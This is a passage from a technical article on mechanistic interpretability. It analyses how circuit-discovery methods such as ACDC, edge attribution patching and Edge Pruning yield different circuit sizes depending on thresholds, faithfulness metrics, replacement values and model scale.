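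They also considered requiring the circuit to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it. But a circuit's score can be above or below the model's during a run, and in an early IOI run it ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. If the circuit scores above the model, deleting a helpful edge brings the two scores closer, so the search removes the edge. It would keep the same edge if the circuit scored below the model. The edge count therefore depends on when the search reaches each edge.

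Setting removed edges to zero instead of to corrupted values raised the docstring count from 98 edges to 177 and the KL divergence from 0.67 to 3.35. The count probably rose because zeros also remove a component's constant offset, which makes more removals fail the test. On the induction task, however, zeros generally gave circuits that matched the model better than corrupted values did, and Conmy and colleagues say they don't know why. No general correction converts a count made with zeros into one made with corrupted values.

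The order of the tests matters most when two edges can stand in for each other. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer that computes

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x - y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the outputs of two heads. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, which makes this an OR gate. With both heads at 1, setting $x$ to 0 changes nothing, so ACDC deletes that edge. Setting $y$ to 0 as well would now change the result from 1 to 0, so the second edge stays. ACDC reports one edge where the model has two, and which one it reports depends only on which it tests first.

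Backup components can produce the same effect in a trained model, and the threshold then determines which edge ACDC keeps. Suppose that removing edge A raises ACDC's metric by only 0.01 because edge B compensates for most of the loss, that removing B has no effect while A is present, and that removing both raises the metric by 0.5. ACDC tests A first. At τ = 0.005 it keeps A and deletes B, and at τ = 0.02 it deletes A and has to keep B, so the two circuits have one edge each but share none.

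By default, ACDC goes from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered to lower-numbered heads within a layer. Conmy and colleagues got better results on the induction task by reversing the order of heads, even though the head numbers are arbitrary labels.

### Small steps can add up

The threshold limits each deletion, not the total. If ACDC deletes $n$ edges and passes through the circuits $H_0 = G, H_1, \dots, H_n$, the final divergence is the sum of the steps:

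$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_i) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{i-1}) \Big) < n\tau.$$

The total damage on the prompts used for the search is therefore below τ times the number of deleted edges. The same argument works for a fall in logit difference. For the docstring runs, the calculated bounds compare with the published damage as follows:

| Run | Edges deleted | Bound on the damage | Damage measured |
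|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.33 |
| KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 1,343 | 128 | 1.2 |
| Logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 1,279 | 86 | 0.16 |
| Logit difference, τ = 0.067, zeros | 1,200 | 80 | 3.4 |

The bound is loose because most deletions increase the damage by far less than τ, and some reduce it. In the first run, the average increase was 0.0003 per edge, about 6% of the threshold. The last two rows have the same threshold and nearly the same bound, but the measured damage differs by a factor of about 20, so τ is a poor predictor of how well the finished circuit works.

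For the 68-edge Greater-Than circuit, the bound on the total change is 521, although the score can only range from −1 to 1. Fifty-three deletions that each lowered the score by just under the threshold would take the model from 84% to zero. ACDC made more than 32,000 deletions and has no rule to prevent this. To guarantee that the total change stays under 0.1 in that graph, a researcher would need a threshold of about 0.000003, and the circuit would probably be huge.

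### Edge attribution patching: a cut in a ranking

Syed and colleagues avoid the separate run for each edge by estimating the effects from a gradient. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, let $z_u$ be the sender's output on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. A first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss $L$ when the edge carries the corrupted value:

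$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L.$$

Here $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input. For a measure such as logit difference, where higher is better, the loss is its negative. Scoring all the edges takes one run on the corrupted prompt, one on the clean prompt and one backward pass. The method averages each edge's scores over many pairs of prompts and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute averages. Bhaskar and colleagues measured 21 seconds for this on 200 IOI examples, compared with more than five hours for ACDC.

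The ranking has no built-in cutoff. Syed and colleagues evaluate their method over all values of $k$, which is sensible for comparing algorithms, but anyone who wants a single circuit still has to choose $k$.

The estimates are also rough. In the docstring model, Syed and colleagues compared them with the true effects of patching each edge and found a weak relation ($R^2 = 0.27$). They conclude from the fitted line's slope of 0.531 that the method makes edges look about twice as important as they are. The slope is weak evidence for this, because with a correlation of about 0.52 (the square root of 0.27), two sets of numbers with the same spread would give a slope of 0.52 anyway. They have better evidence from several edges with extreme scores. When they moved each edge gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, the effect flattened out, so a straight line from the clean end overshoots.

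A gradient can also be zero. In the OR gate with both inputs at 1, a small change in either input has no effect, so both edges score zero and a ranking would put them at the bottom. KL divergence is at its minimum when the circuit equals the full model, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use task-specific measures.

Hanna and colleagues solve this by taking the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Their variant, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), blends the token embeddings of the corrupted prompt, $x'$, with those of the clean prompt, $x$, in $m$ steps:

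$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \frac{j}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

With $m = 1$ this is the original method. In the OR gate, suppose both inputs rise together from 0 to 1 in five steps. The gradient has size 1 at 0.2 and 0.4 and is zero at 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so each edge scores 0.4. Ranking edges by score can therefore recover both, whereas ACDC kept only one and the single gradient scored both at zero.

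Hanna and colleagues use five integrated gradients steps, far fewer than the 20 to 300 usually recommended, and three would have been enough on the tasks they checked. The extra steps don't consistently make the estimates more accurate, but they improve the top of the edge ranking, from which the circuit is chosen.

### Why a budget of 1,000 edges can return 807

Even $k$ is not always the number in the final circuit, because Hanna and colleagues delete dead ends before testing. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, a budget of 1,000 edges shrank to these sizes:

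| Scores from | Edges left of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 807 |
| EAP-IG | 916 |
| EAP-IG with KL divergence | 970 |

With budgets of 100 and 200 edges, ordinary edge attribution patching produced empty circuits. The method had scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP too low, and without that edge much of the circuit had no connection to the input. A chart that plots these results by budget would show the empty circuits as having 100 and 200 edges.

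A researcher can also choose $k$ automatically. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a language model that isn't a transformer, describes sorting the edges by score and then using binary search to find the smallest set that reaches a target value of the metric.

The binary search may return a larger circuit than necessary if adding edges can take a circuit back below the target. The Winobias circuits show that this can happen, since their faithfulness first fell and then rose as edges were added.

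Ranking has a further limit, because it scores each edge as if all the others were intact. Tan and colleagues derive how far this can mislead for two edges that enter the same component. If patching them changes the component's input by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the damage from patching both differs from the sum of the separate damages by approximately

$$\Delta_1^\top Q\, \Delta_2,$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric at that input. When this term is large, no list of individual scores can give the right damage for every set of edges, however accurate each score is.

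### Edge Pruning: a target that the run may miss

Bhaskar and colleagues let the edges compete during training. Every edge has a mask between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted values, so a mask of 0.3 passes on 30% of the clean value and 70% of the corrupted one. The model's own weights stay frozen. Random noise in the masks during training, followed by a stretch and a clip, lets them reach exactly 0 or 1. Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty,

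$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2,$$

where $s$ is the current sparsity and $t$ the target. The factors $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ also change during training, in the direction that makes the penalty larger, so a circuit that lags behind the target comes under growing pressure. In GPT-2 small, the target rises from 0 to its final value over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps.

Runs usually end slightly below the target sparsity $t$, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting $t$ above 1 for very sparse circuits. They used targets of up to 1.1 in GPT-2 small and 1.2 in CodeLlama-13B. No circuit can reach a sparsity above 1, because that would mean removing more edges than the model has. At these values, $t$ only controls how strongly training pushes toward sparsity.

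Each component also has a mask, and an edge survives only if both its own mask and its sender's mask do. Without these component masks, training had trouble reaching high sparsities. They have a separate sparsity target, such as 0.72 for IOI, which came from a few pilot runs. The final rounding step averages all the masks and searches for a cut-off that keeps that share of them. For example, if the masks on 32,491 edges average 0.03, about 975 of them become 1. The cut-off usually lies between 0.2 and 0.8, but a researcher can choose a different one to get an exact number of edges.

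The CodeLlama-13B circuits show that the researcher directly sets little of the final edge count. Bhaskar and colleagues trained one circuit on Boolean expressions with a written instruction and another on the same task with three worked examples in the prompt. Both runs had the same targets, but they returned 1,041 and 1,464 edges, respectively.

The edge count is stable across training runs, at least in GPT-2 small. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the training with 12 random starting points for each of three tasks and got nearly the same sparsity and KL divergence each time. The choice of edges varied more. Any two circuits for the same task generally shared 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. If the two circuits are the same size, about 18% to 33% of the edges in each are missing from the other. A reproducible count is therefore weak evidence that the method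 has found *the* circuit, since many different sets of about the same number of edges work about equally well.

### Combining a ranking with a slower search

Syed and colleagues suggested running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. On the docstring task, this combination recovered the known edges better than edge attribution patching alone. However, ACDC then starts from a circuit that has already lost some accuracy, and the threshold τ doesn't limit that initial loss.

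Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, run Edge Pruning second, after ranking the edges by score. They discard the lowest-ranked edges with a loose cutoff and use the scores of the rest to set the masks' starting values. On IOI in GPT-2 small, at about 94% sparsity, this took 1,579 seconds instead of 2,921. The KL divergence was nearly the same (0.188 against 0.190), and the logit difference was slightly lower (3.42 against 3.48).

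The loose first cut matters because some heads in the IOI circuit have low individual scores but work together. A strict ranking removed several of the heads that steer the circuit away from the repeated name, while the hybrid kept them. Gu and colleagues tested only this task and model, and they did not optimise the first cut. The hybrid also has two settings instead of one. The stated tolerance on the sparsity is half a percentage point either way, or about 160 edges in GPT-2 small, which is more than twice the 68 edges in the Greater-Than circuit.

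### The same threshold in a finer graph

With a fixed threshold, ACDC can keep an edge in a coarse graph but delete all of its parts in a finer one. Suppose that removing one coarse edge raises the KL divergence by 0.04. At τ = 0.005, ACDC keeps it. If the edge is instead split into ten parts that each add 0.004 when removed, every part falls below the threshold. ACDC then deletes all ten, one after another, and the KL divergence rises by the full 0.04.

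This example assumes that the damages add up. KL divergence often behaves differently close to the full model. Because its gradient is zero there, small disturbances in the same direction raise it roughly with the square of their total. The first of the ten parts then costs only 0.0004, the second 0.0012 and the seventh 0.0052, at which point ACDC stops deleting and keeps the last four. (Taken one at a time, the ten parts would seem to be worth 0.004 in all. The other nine tenths of the damage come from the kind of interaction that Tan and colleagues describe.) The next table gives the number of edges that ACDC keeps at τ = 0.005 for other splits of the same edge:

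| Parts | Kept if damage adds up | Kept if damage grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

In both columns the count first rises and then falls to zero, although the model and the importance of the connection are the same in every row. A finer graph can therefore give a larger or a smaller count at the same threshold, and we can't infer anything about the model from the direction of the change alone. The count also depends on how evenly the connection's importance is split among the parts. If one of the twenty parts accounts for all of it, ACDC keeps only that part's edge.

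Dividing τ by the number of parts would keep all ten parts in the additive example, but edges in a real graph split into different numbers of parts. When the MLPs of GPT-2 small are split into neurons, an edge between two heads stays whole, while an edge between two MLPs becomes 9.4 million edges. To keep all of those when the effect is spread evenly over them, the threshold would have to fall from 0.005 to about $5 \times 10^{-10}$, which is probably smaller than the rounding errors in the calculation. At that threshold, ACDC would also keep almost any edge between heads whose removal does measurable damage.

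With a fixed budget of $k$ edges, the count stays at $k$, but splitting some edges shifts the list towards the unsplit ones. The score in edge attribution patching is proportional to the change in what the edge carries, so the signed scores of the parts add up to the score of the whole. If an edge with a score of 0.04 is split into ten, the parts have an average score of 0.004, and an average part ranks below an unsplit edge with a score of 0.005. With a fixed sparsity, the count grows in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. Keeping 3% of the edges in GPT-2 small gives 348 edges with unsplit heads, 975 with split heads and about 19 million with single neurons.

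Published thresholds come from different graphs. Conmy and colleagues used τ = 0.0575 for the IOI circuit with unsplit heads and τ = 0.00398 for the 443-edge IOI circuit with separate queries, keys and values. For gendered pronouns they used τ = 0.05 in a graph that also separates five of the token positions. The same τ is stricter in some of these graphs than in others, so using one threshold for all three wouldn't have made the edge counts comparable. A fair comparison between a coarse circuit and a fine one has to let the thresholds differ and hold the total damage equal, measured on the finished circuits with the same replacement values.

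## How many edges a chosen level of faithfulness requires

To compare circuits at equal total damage, we have to fix the faithfulness first and then ask for the size. Take one graph, one set of prompts, one metric and one replacement scheme. Let $F(C)$ be the faithfulness of circuit $C$, on a scale where the full model scores 1. The size function is the smallest number of edges that comes close enough to the model:

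$$n(f) = \min\{\,|C| : |1 - F(C)| \le 1 - f\,\}.$$

At $f = 0.9$, a circuit must score between 0.9 and 1.1. The upper limit excludes circuits that exaggerate the behaviour. For KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect match, the condition becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le d$ for some chosen $d$. Every circuit that meets a strict target also meets a looser one, so $n(f)$ never falls as $f$ rises, even if faithfulness rises and falls during a particular search.

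A published circuit gives an upper bound on $n(f)$. If a 68-edge circuit has faithfulness $f$, then $n(f) \le 68$. Showing that 68 is the minimum would require ruling out every smaller circuit, and the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 small has about $5 \times 10^{207}$ sets of 67 edges. The obvious lower bounds are too low to help. On IOI, for example, a head has to pick up the name and pass it to the output, which takes at least two edges.

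### Why searches don't return the minimum

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish *minimal* from *minimum* circuits. A circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it still works, and minimum if no working circuit in the network is smaller. Suppose that edge A can do a task alone and that edges B and C can do it together. A search that deletes A first ends with B and C. This circuit is minimal because removing either edge would break it, but it has twice as many edges as the minimum circuit, which is A alone. ACDC doesn't guarantee even a minimal circuit, because it tests each edge only once.

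One problem they analyse is to find at most $u$ neurons in a multi-layer perceptron that reproduce the network's output on a given input, or to report that no such set exists. Many variants of this problem are NP-hard, so unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. The difficulty remains even for shallow networks. For many of the problems they study, there is also no efficient algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal answer.

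These proofs concern neurons in perceptrons, not edges in transformers, and they describe the worst case. IOI in GPT-2 small could be an easy case. But the results make it unlikely that anyone will find a fast method with a guarantee for all models. ACDC, edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning have no such guarantee.

Adolfi and colleagues show that a more modest goal is feasible. The full network produces the behaviour and the empty one usually doesn't, so removing units one at a time, in any order, must break the behaviour at some step. Binary search finds such a step quickly. The circuit just before that step can't lose the next unit, though it may contain many others that it could lose. They call such a circuit quasi-minimal. A binary search down a ranked list of edges, like the one in the Mamba study, likewise shows only that the circuit needs the last edge included, because it doesn't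 test whether the circuit needs the others.

### Three targets that can disagree

Researchers usually define the required faithfulness as a maximum KL divergence, a minimum share of the logit difference recovered, or a minimum rate of agreement with the model's most probable token. A circuit can meet two of these targets and miss the third. In this invented example, the targets are a KL divergence of at most 0.1, at least 90% of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and the same top token as the model. The calculation treats all other tokens as a single token.

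| | Mary | John | them | Other | KL divergence | Logit difference recovered | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 | 100% | Mary |
| Circuit P | 0.36 | 0.045 | 0.39 | 0.205 | 0.005 | 100% | **them** |
| Circuit Q | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.05 | **50%** | Mary |
| Circuit R | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.65** | 100% | Mary |

Circuit P's output is almost identical to the model's, but the small difference changes the top token. Agreement on the top token is a stricter test when the model gives its leading tokens similar probabilities than when one token is far more probable than the rest.

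The CodeLlama-13B circuits show a similar disagreement on real data. Bhaskar and colleagues tested each circuit on Boolean expressions in two ways: how often it gives the right answer, and how often it gives the same answer as the model. These are the results with the written instruction as the prompt:

| Circuit | Edges | Right answers | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 100% |
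| Found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 90.00% |
| Found with worked examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 84.50% |
| Edges that both circuits contain | 653 | 72.50% | 79.75% |

The 1,041-edge circuit retains 97% of the model's accuracy, so it would pass a target of 95% of that accuracy but fail a target of 95% agreement with the model. If both always answer "True" or "False", then on about 6.4% of the prompts the model is right and the circuit is wrong, and on about 3.6% the circuit is right and the model is wrong. That 3.6% raises the circuit's accuracy, but the circuit doesn't explain what the model does on those prompts.

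Averages can also hide a circuit that barely does the task. An Edge Pruning circuit for gendered pronouns, with 99.79% sparsity or about 68 edges, favours the right pronoun by 0.97 logits on average, but the right pronoun is its top token on only 55% of prompts. A circuit could get such numbers by favouring "he" whatever the name is. With equal numbers of male and female names, a logit difference of +3 on male names and −1 on female names averages +1, and the right pronoun is ahead on half the prompts.

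Even "share of the logit difference" has two definitions. Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's score by the model's. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, first subtracts the score of the empty circuit, in which every component is patched:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference and $G$ is the full model. Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, so the full model scores 4 and the empty circuit scores −4. A circuit that scores 2 recovers 50% by the simple ratio and 75% by this formula. A circuit that scores 0 favors neither name but recovers 50% by the formula. A target of 80% therefore requires a score of 3.2 by the simple ratio but only 2.4 by the formula, and the lower score may need fewer edges.

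### The same circuit with other replacements

*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders) lists six choices behind a faithfulness score: how finely to divide the model, whether to patch nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to patch in, whether to treat token positions separately, whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it. The paper compares seven earlier papers, no two of which made the same six choices.

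The 87% score of the hand-found IOI circuit comes from patching heads with means and keeping the circuit's heads only at the token positions it specifies. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

- Patching edges instead of whole nodes raised the score substantially.
- Corrupted values gave lower scores than means, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ignoring the specified token positions lowered the score.

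Some combinations of test settings gave faithfulness scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%. When the test patched edges at specific positions with mean activations, the median score was well over 100%. The researchers consider edges at specific positions the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the model. The same list of edges could therefore meet a target of 90%, overshoot it or fall far short of it, depending on the test.

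The faithfulness percentage also depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues average the logit differences over all prompts and then take the ratio. Taking a ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the ratios (75% and 1,000%) is 538%. Miller and colleagues found prompts on which the IOI circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

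The values that replace removed edges also affect which edges belong in the smallest circuit. In the compiled transformer that computes the proportion of x's, one edge from the input to an attention head carries only information about token positions. The circuit needs that edge when removed edges are replaced with zeros, but not when they are replaced with corrupted values. Conmy and colleagues had tested searches that used corrupted values against a reference circuit that was appropriate for zeros. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the replacement values, and adapted Subnetwork Probing and HISP to work on edges, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined without a specified replacement and metric.

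The prompts are also part of the definition. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that earlier work usually tested circuits on the same examples used to find them. A search can then keep edges that only fit quirks of those examples. Their own test sets were separate, with 36,084 prompts for IOI. *Certified Circuits* (2026) deals with a related problem, which is that a discovered circuit changes when the dataset for the same concept changes.

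### Edge Pruning and ACDC at equal faithfulness

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues compared equally faithful circuits on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. An Edge Pruning circuit with 98.8% sparsity matched an ACDC circuit with 96.8% sparsity in both KL divergence and logit difference. In the 32,491-edge graph, these sparsities correspond to about 390 and 1,040 edges. Bhaskar and colleagues report that the ACDC circuit had just over 2.65 times as many edges as the Edge Pruning circuit.

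The model, task, graph, metric and replacement scheme were the same, so the extra 650 edges result from how ACDC searches and are not required for IOI in GPT-2 small. At this level of faithfulness, $n$ is at most about 390, and a better method may lower that bound again.

The level itself was probably low. Bhaskar and colleagues also report the KL divergence of all three methods on IOI at 96.6% sparsity, or about 1,100 edges:

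| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

If a model were certain of the right name, a coin toss between the two names would have a KL divergence of 0.69 (ln 2) from it. ACDC did worse than that with 1,100 edges. The 1,040-edge circuit in the matched comparison was slightly smaller, so its KL divergence was probably around 0.9 as well. The factor of 2.65 therefore seems to come from comparing two circuits that both describe the model poorly. At a KL divergence of 0.25, Edge Pruning needs no more than about 1,100 edges, but the table doesn't include an ACDC circuit that reaches this level, and the gap there could be much larger.

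The ranking of the methods also depends on the task and the level, so a single matched comparison can't show which method finds smaller circuits in general. On gendered pronouns and on a version of IOI with a single template, Edge Pruning was only slightly better than the others, and only at high sparsity. On Greater-Than, edge attribution patching did better than ACDC in very small circuits and still did reasonably well at 99.5% sparsity, or about 160 edges.

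### Scoring a whole range of sizes

*MIB* measures the faithfulness of each method's circuits at ten size limits instead of choosing one level of faithfulness. The limits are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges, which in GPT-2 small range from 32 edges to 32,491. This gives a curve of faithfulness against size for each method, and reading off the size at a given faithfulness $f$ gives an upper bound on $n(f)$.

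The benchmark turns the curve into two scores:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $k$ is the share of edges in the circuit. A high CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) means that the method finds components that help with the task. It rewards circuits that do better than the model. CMD (integrated circuit–model distance) penalises differences in either direction, so 0 is best. It is closer to the definition of $n(f)$, and it suits researchers who also want the components that work against the task.

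Both integrals run over the share of edges on a linear scale, so they give small circuits very little weight. Under the benchmark's trapezoidal rule, the weights work out to 1.4% of the score for the four sizes up to 1% and 85% for the three largest. A method that recovers nothing below 1% of the edges and everything from there on needs ten times as many edges as one that finds a perfect circuit with 0.1%, but its CMD is worse by only 0.0065. A method that is perfect at every size except 50%, where it recovers 95%, loses 0.02. The scores therefore mostly reflect circuits far larger than the ones researchers try to explain. For small circuits, comparing individual points on the curve is more informative.

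In the benchmark's own experiments, the best results came from attribution methods, such as edge attribution patching, and methods that train masks, such as Edge Pruning. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that in the 2025 competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well. For GPT-2 small, only the IOI curves are very informative, because the model answers 92% of the IOI prompts correctly but no more than 10% on any other task.

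### How many edges a published circuit can lose

Researchers can also start from a finished circuit and check whether it contains unnecessary edges. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, needed a standard for how small an effect has to be before an edge counts as unnecessary. Their test works like this:

1. Remove one edge from the circuit and record the average absolute change in its score over the prompts.
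2. Add a random path from input to output to the original circuit, so that it gains at least one new edge. Remove one of the new edges and record the change. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Call the original edge unnecessary if the data reject the hypothesis that its effect is larger than 90% of the effects in step 2.

The random edges are presumably useless, so their effects show how much the score moves when nothing important is missing. Shi and colleagues suggest that this could also provide a principled threshold for ACDC. They tested six circuits, then removed edges from the three below that had failed or might have, beginning with the least important:

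| Circuit | Result of the test | Edges it could lose with little or no change in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Minimal | None identified |
| Induction, two-layer model | Minimal | None identified |
| Docstring | Contradictory | A small subset |
| IOI | Not minimal | About 20% |
| Greater-Than | Not minimal | About 50% |

The Greater-Than circuit was the 262-edge reconstruction, so about 131 edges are enough for the same score. If the IOI circuit was the 1,041-edge reconstruction, about 830 edges would remain. Both figures are again upper bounds, because they come from removing edges in only one order.

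The paper's main text describes the docstring circuit as minimal, but its appendix lists only the induction circuit and the compiled programs as passing, and reports that fewer than half of the docstring edges had a significant effect. The main text explains that random edges in this small model have effects close to zero, so an edge can easily exceed them, but this doesn't resolve the contradiction.

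A minimal result means only that the test found no unnecessary edge when removing one edge at a time. The test would pass the circuit of B and C in the example above, although A alone would be enough. Removing an edge from the circuit can also have a different effect from removing it from the model. Bhaskar and colleagues found that edges important to the model were also important to their circuits, but that some edges with no effect in the model had a small effect in the circuit. This is probably because the circuit has lost the backup components that would have compensated.

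Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. This shows that the circuits contain edges that matter, but not that they are small. If a task depends on 22 edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 0.9, it keeps all 22 with a probability of $0.9^{22}$, or just under 10%, so most random circuits would lack an edge the task needs. This is only a rough model, because their random circuits consist of whole paths.

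In another test, they counted how often the circuit scored higher than the model on individual prompts. If the two were equivalent, this would happen about half the time. It happened on 24% of IOI prompts, 10% of docstring prompts, 7% of Greater-Than prompts and 3% of induction prompts. So even the induction circuit, which passed the minimality test, consistently does worse than its model. Matching the model would probably take more edges.

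### What the last few points cost

How fast $n(f)$ rises depends on how the model distributes the work. Suppose that each edge contributes a fixed share of the behaviour and that the shares simply add up. The next table gives the number of edges required for three invented distributions in a graph of 32,491 edges:

| Share recovered | 100 edges contribute equally | Each edge contributes 2% less than the one before | The edge ranked $i$ contributes in proportion to $1/i$ |
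|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 35 | 135 |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 3,600 |
| 90% | 90 | 114 | 10,900 |
| 99% | 99 | 228 | 29,100 |

In the first case, the last few percentage points of faithfulness require no more edges than any others. In the second, going from 90% to 99% doubles the size of the circuit. In the third, recovering half of the behaviour takes 135 edges, but recovering the last 10% takes two thirds of the graph, because thousands of edges each contribute a tiny amount. A researcher who stopped at 50% would find circuits of similar size in all three cases.

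On IOI, the published circuits show diminishing returns from adding edges. Edge Pruning's KL divergence was probably around 0.9 with about 390 edges and 0.25 with about 1,100. Gu and colleagues measured 0.19 for the same method at about 94% sparsity, or roughly 1,900 edges. The first 700 extra edges reduced the divergence by about 0.65, and the next 800 by only 0.06. The runs differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

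In practice, edges' contributions don't simply add up, and this changes both ends of the curve. At the low end, a circuit recovers nothing until it contains a complete path from the input to the output. If ten edges form a chain and the task needs all of them, then $n(f)$ is 10 for every target above zero. The compiled programs come close to this extreme. Only a few of their edges contribute, so the last few points of faithfulness require no more edges.

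The choice of metric also matters at high levels of faithfulness. Close to the full model, KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance. If it did so over the whole range, a circuit missing 10% of the effect would have only 1% of the divergence of an empty circuit. Closing 99% of the gap in KL divergence would then take as many edges as recovering 90% of the logit difference, which in the last column of the table is 10,900 edges instead of 29,100. But KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it may require edges that only affect tokens irrelevant to the task.

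The last few points of faithfulness can also seem to require fewer edges when errors cancel. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M, so its logit difference was more than three times the model's. A circuit in a model from Google's Gemma family scored 0.07. These circuits consist of learned features, not edges between heads and MLPs. As the researchers lowered the threshold and let in more features, faithfulness approached 1 slowly and with reversals. If a search scores 0.8 with 200 edges and 1.3 with 300, it may come very close to 1 somewhere in between, and we would have to conclude that $n(0.99)$ is below 300. But the score could be close to 1 only because edges that would have lowered it are still missing. A limit on the difference for each prompt, or on KL divergence,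 would expose many of these coincidences and raise the number of edges required.

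## Absolute counts and percentages across models of different size

Researchers often report a circuit's size as a percentage of the model's edges. This is equivalent to reporting the count within one graph, but a circuit in a larger model can have more edges and still be a smaller percentage of the total. This is because the total number of edges grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer.

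A circuit with 400 edges would be 1.2% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. A model with twice as many layers and twice as many heads per layer has 506,629 edges, about 16 times as many. If its circuit for the same task has 2,000 edges, that circuit is five times as large but only 0.4% of the graph. It would need more than 6,200 edges to stay at 1.2%.

We should also expect the percentage to fall by default as models grow. Suppose a circuit always includes the same share of a model's components, and each one reads from about the same number of others. The circuit's edge count then grows in proportion to the number of components, while the model's total edge count grows with the square of that number. With ten times as many components, the circuit would have ten times as many edges, but the percentage would be a tenth as large. A low percentage in a large model is therefore weak evidence that the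 model uses a small mechanism for the task.

### Two circuits in CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues describe their CodeLlama-13B circuits as having less than 0.04% of the model's 3.88 million edges. The circuit they found with a written instruction has 1,041 edges (0.027%), and the one they found with three worked examples has 1,464 (0.038%). The IOI reconstruction in GPT-2 small has as many edges as the smaller of these circuits, but it makes up 3.2% of its graph, a share more than 100 times as large.

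The Boolean expressions in the task have three to six literals and up to three levels of nesting. With worked examples in the prompt, the circuits perform as follows:

| Circuit | Edges | Right answers | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 89.25% | 100% |
| Found with worked examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 91.25% |
| Found with the instruction | 1,041 | 74.50% | 79.00% |
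| Edges that both circuits contain | 653 | 68.25% | 72.50% |

Each circuit keeps about 97% or 98% of the model's accuracy on the kind of prompt used to find it. The circuit for worked examples has 41% more edges than the other, although the model, the task and the training targets are the same. If changing the prompt can make this much difference, a 41% difference in edge count between circuits from two models would be weak evidence about the models' sizes.

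The 653 shared edges are 63% of the smaller circuit and 45% of the larger one. They are 35% of the edges in at least one of the two circuits, compared with 50% to 70% for repeated runs on a single task in GPT-2 small. Each circuit also loses accuracy when run on the other's prompts, so Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt share much, but not all, of their mechanism.

They put the overlap at more than 1,700 times the amount expected by chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share 0.39 edges on average, which makes the factor about 1,660. The factor is this large mainly because the graph is so large. In GPT-2 small, two circuits of the same sizes that also shared 653 edges would overlap only 14 times as much as expected by chance. Multiples of chance therefore have the same problem as percentages when the graphs differ in size.

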